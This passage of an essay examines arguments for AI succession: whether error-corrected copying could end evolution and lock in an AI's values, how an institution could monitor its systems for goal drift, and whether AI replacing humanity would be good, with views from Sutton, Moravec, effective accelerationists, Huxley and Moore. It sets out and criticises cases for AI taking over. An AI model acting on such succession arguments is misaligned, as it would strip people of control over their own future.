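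The effect of selection also depends on the number of generations. *Space races* notes that Hanson's colonists make short hops and so go through many generations, while settlers who travelled very long distances would go through few. In ten generations, a variant with a 1 per cent advantage would rise only from 1 to about 1.1 per cent of a population.

Patient colonists could also compete without giving up their values. They could expand as fast as the most aggressive settlers and put off everything else until no empty stars remained within reach. Suppose that storing their long-term plans slowed their ships by one part in a billion. After 5 billion light years they would be 5 light years behind, roughly the distance between neighbouring stars. If the race went on forever, even that slight difference in speed would eventually become a decisive handicap. But the race has to end, because the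 universe is expanding and galaxies beyond a certain distance will always be out of reach.

This is a strong objection to the claim that competition must produce colonists who care only about expansion. But it assumes that the colonists can hold the stars they have settled, and that they use up only a modest share of the universe's resources as they expand. Most importantly, it assumes that they will still want the same things billions of years later, after copying themselves many times.

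### How succession could end evolution

Selection needs heritable variation, and digital copying could remove nearly all of it. Suppose that a complete description of an AI system takes 10¹² bits, and that each bit has a chance of 10⁻³⁰ of changing during copying without anyone correcting it. If the system makes 10¹⁵ copies, the expected number of altered copies is

10¹⁵ × 10¹² × 10⁻³⁰ = 10⁻³.

There would be about one chance in a thousand of a single altered copy in the entire population. Human reproduction is nothing like this.

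Repetition can achieve an error rate of 10⁻³⁰. Suppose the system stores each bit in seven places, each copy has a 10⁻¹⁰ chance of flipping, and a majority vote decides the true value. The vote goes wrong only if at least four of the seven copies flip. There are 35 ways to choose four copies out of seven, so the chance is about 35 × 10⁻⁴⁰, or 3.5 × 10⁻³⁹. This assumes that the errors are independent, but an intruder or a fault in the machinery that counts the votes could spoil all seven copies at once.

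Bostrom adds that engineers could encrypt a machine's design so that almost any random change would destroy it, leaving the mutation no working descendants. A lineage that arose by blind selection could therefore build a successor that hardly evolves. In Cairns-Smith's theory, clay gave way to a better hereditary material that went on evolving, but a digital successor could be the last replicator in the sequence.

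Accurate copying prevents new mutations but does not remove existing differences. Selection can still replace one design with a competing one, and it stops only when a single design remains or all the remaining designs are equally fit. Bostrom likewise argues that if a few minds that care only about spreading are present at the start, perfect copying preserves them until they outcompete the others.

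Deliberate redesign could also bring variation back. A successor that never changed would be helpless against new problems, so it would have reason to learn and to improve itself. Suppose that each redesign has a one-in-a-million chance of altering its values by mistake. After a million redesigns, the chance that the values have survived unaltered is

(1 − 10⁻⁶)^(10⁶) ≈ 0.37.

Raising this to 99 per cent would require reducing the chance of a mistake to about one in 100 million. Even if every file were copied perfectly, the mind that the files described could slowly become a different one.

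Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in 2022 that goal drift can probably be prevented. If engineers could keep an AI system's goals in a separate file that learning never touched, error correction would be enough to preserve them. Human values do not seem to work like that, since they are spread across many habits and intuitions, and the same may be true of an AI's goals. If so, an institution could watch its systems for changes and correct them, or keep the systems away from situations that might confuse them. Bostrom has a similar idea, which he calls a safety pact. Before changing itself, an upload makes a copy and gives the copy the right to undo the change if the original would not have approved of the result.

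Finnveden and his co-authors think that if one institution with such systems also dominated the world, it could pursue the same goals for millions and perhaps trillions of years. They call this lock-in. The institution could store its values in many places and watch for possible rivals. They claim that lock-in is feasible, but not that it is likely, and they note that nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably pursue the goals people intend.

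Others are more doubtful. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky lists lock-in among the weakest parts of his case that this may be the most important century in history. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a reply to the philosopher William MacAskill, Hanson doubts that one AI system will improve so fast that it takes over. He adds that even a power that ruled the earth would meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years. Finnveden and his co-authors make an exception for aliens too. But a billion years is about 200,000 times as long as people have had writing, so a lock-in that lasted only until then could still matter.

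Redesign restores evolution only if different designers compete or the monitoring fails. Rival companies that kept improving their AI systems would supply variation indefinitely, even if their computers copied files perfectly. A singleton could change its systems as often as it liked and still allow only changes that served its purposes. Much would depend on who set those purposes, because any values it inherited from earlier competition would also become permanent.

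### From what will happen to what is good

Writers who welcome succession often claim that successors will come, that they will be good, and that people should not resist them. Each claim needs its own argument, because successors might come without being good, and people might have reason to resist even good ones.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on machine learning, argued in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that control will inevitably pass to AI or to people whom AI has enhanced. He reasoned that no government or organization speaks for all of humanity, that researchers will work out how intelligence works and will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power over time.

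Sutton and Bostrom both start from the same lack of coordination, which Sutton treats as settled and Bostrom hopes to change. In arguing that intelligence leads to power, Sutton also assumes that greater intelligence would help AI systems take resources that people need.

Sutton also thinks the change would be good. He describes a universe that passed from dust to stars and then to life, and is now passing from things that replicate to things that are designed. He thinks people should be proud of their part in this and may choose to regard AI systems as their offspring. Hans Moravec had taken the same attitude to his "mind children". In *Robot* (1999) he wrote that humans should give them every advantage and "bow out" when humans can no longer contribute. Both expect the change to produce minds far greater than human ones. On this view, people would lose control, and in Moravec's version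 eventually their place in the world, but their knowledge and culture would live on.

Parents know that their children will be conscious and will enjoy many of the things they enjoy. Comparing machine successors to children assumes the same of machines, but nobody knows this, and Bostrom questions it. Children also do not normally leave their parents without a home or a say in their own lives.

Effective accelerationists, who want AI and other technology to advance as fast as possible, appeal to physics instead. In a 2022 manifesto, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, writing as "Beff Jezos", and an anonymous co-author argued that matter tends to arrange itself in ways that capture and use more energy, and that life and civilization are products of this tendency. They proposed to follow the "will of the universe" and said they had no particular loyalty to biological life. They hope for a growing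 civilization that spreads intelligence through space, and fear that caution would lead to stagnation or to control by a few.

Even if the tendency exists, it gives nobody a reason to help it along. Releasing energy quickly doesn't make something worth promoting, since a forest fire does that too. Opposing new data centres is as consistent with the laws of thermodynamics as building them.

T. H. Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, rejected this kind of inference in *Evolution and Ethics*, a lecture he gave at Oxford in 1893. He complained that people take "fittest" to mean "best". He pointed out that if the northern hemisphere cooled, the fittest plants might be lichens and the microscopic organisms that turn snow red. Evolution had produced immoral feelings as well as moral ones, he argued, and a thief follows nature as much as a philanthropist does. Huxley thought that ethical progress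 depends on combating the natural process, much as a gardener keeps out weeds that would otherwise take over.

G. E. Moore made the logical point in *Principia Ethica* (1903), partly in response to the philosopher Herbert Spencer, who he thought had come close to treating "more evolved" as if it meant "better". If the two meant the same, asking whether something more evolved is good would be as pointless as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried, but it clearly isn't. Philosophers have since noticed a gap in this argument, because people could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O even though the two are the same thing. Moore therefore did not prove that goodness cannot be some natural property, but he did show that anyone who identifies it with evolutionary success has to give a reason. Huxley's lichens are evidence against that identification.

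Bostrom gives the example of a plague that kills every mammal. The plague would have proved fitter than the mammals, but nobody would call that a good result. If evolution had a built-in direction towards complexity or intelligence, people might be able to predict where it would lead, but they would still have to judge whether that outcome was worth having.

A defender of succession can avoid the fallacy by saying what would make a successor good. Daniel Faggella, a writer on AI, held a symposium on this question in San Francisco in June 2025. He calls an AI system a "worthy successor" if it is so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. It must be conscious and able to keep developing new abilities and kinds of value. His standard would exclude Bostrom's economy of unconscious modules. It is hard to apply, though, because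 there is no accepted test for machine consciousness, and systems trained on human writing can describe feelings whether or not they have any.

Some people would object even to a worthy successor. In "The Human Prejudice" (2006), the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the world would be better without humans in charge. He thought it reasonable for a person to side with humanity anyway, as people do with their families. Others think loyalty to a species is no better than loyalty to a race. The two sides may agree completely on what the successors would be like and still disagree about whether people have lost something the successors cannot replace.

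### Whether people should resist

Even if AI will inevitably replace humanity someday, people can still influence which systems do so, how long it takes, and whether anyone alive at the time suffers or dies. Medicine is likewise worthwhile even though everyone dies eventually, because it matters when and how they die. Believing that replacement is inevitable can also make it more likely, since people who think resistance is hopeless will not attempt it.

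A successor's value also doesn't give it a right to take over. Most people think it wrong to kill someone to put a happier person in their place, or to seize a country because one could govern it better. Even those who care only about results have reason to be wary, because extinction is irreversible and they could be wrong about the successors. If the successors' lives would be very good, waiting a century or two would lose some of that good. Unless a catastrophe struck in the meantime, though, the loss would be only a tiny fraction, because the reachable universe will last for billions of years.

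Opinions varied widely in 2025 and 2026. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be safe. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, signed it. Estep, by contrast, favours merging with AI.

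Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, applied selection to the debate itself in an October 2025 essay, "The Memetics of AI Successionism". People who build AI while fearing that it may destroy humanity feel a painful conflict. Believing that humanity's replacement would be noble or unavoidable relieves that conflict, so such beliefs may spread whether or not they are true. The belief that humanity is irreplaceable could also spread regardless of its truth, because it is flattering. The popularity of either belief is therefore poor evidence that it is true.
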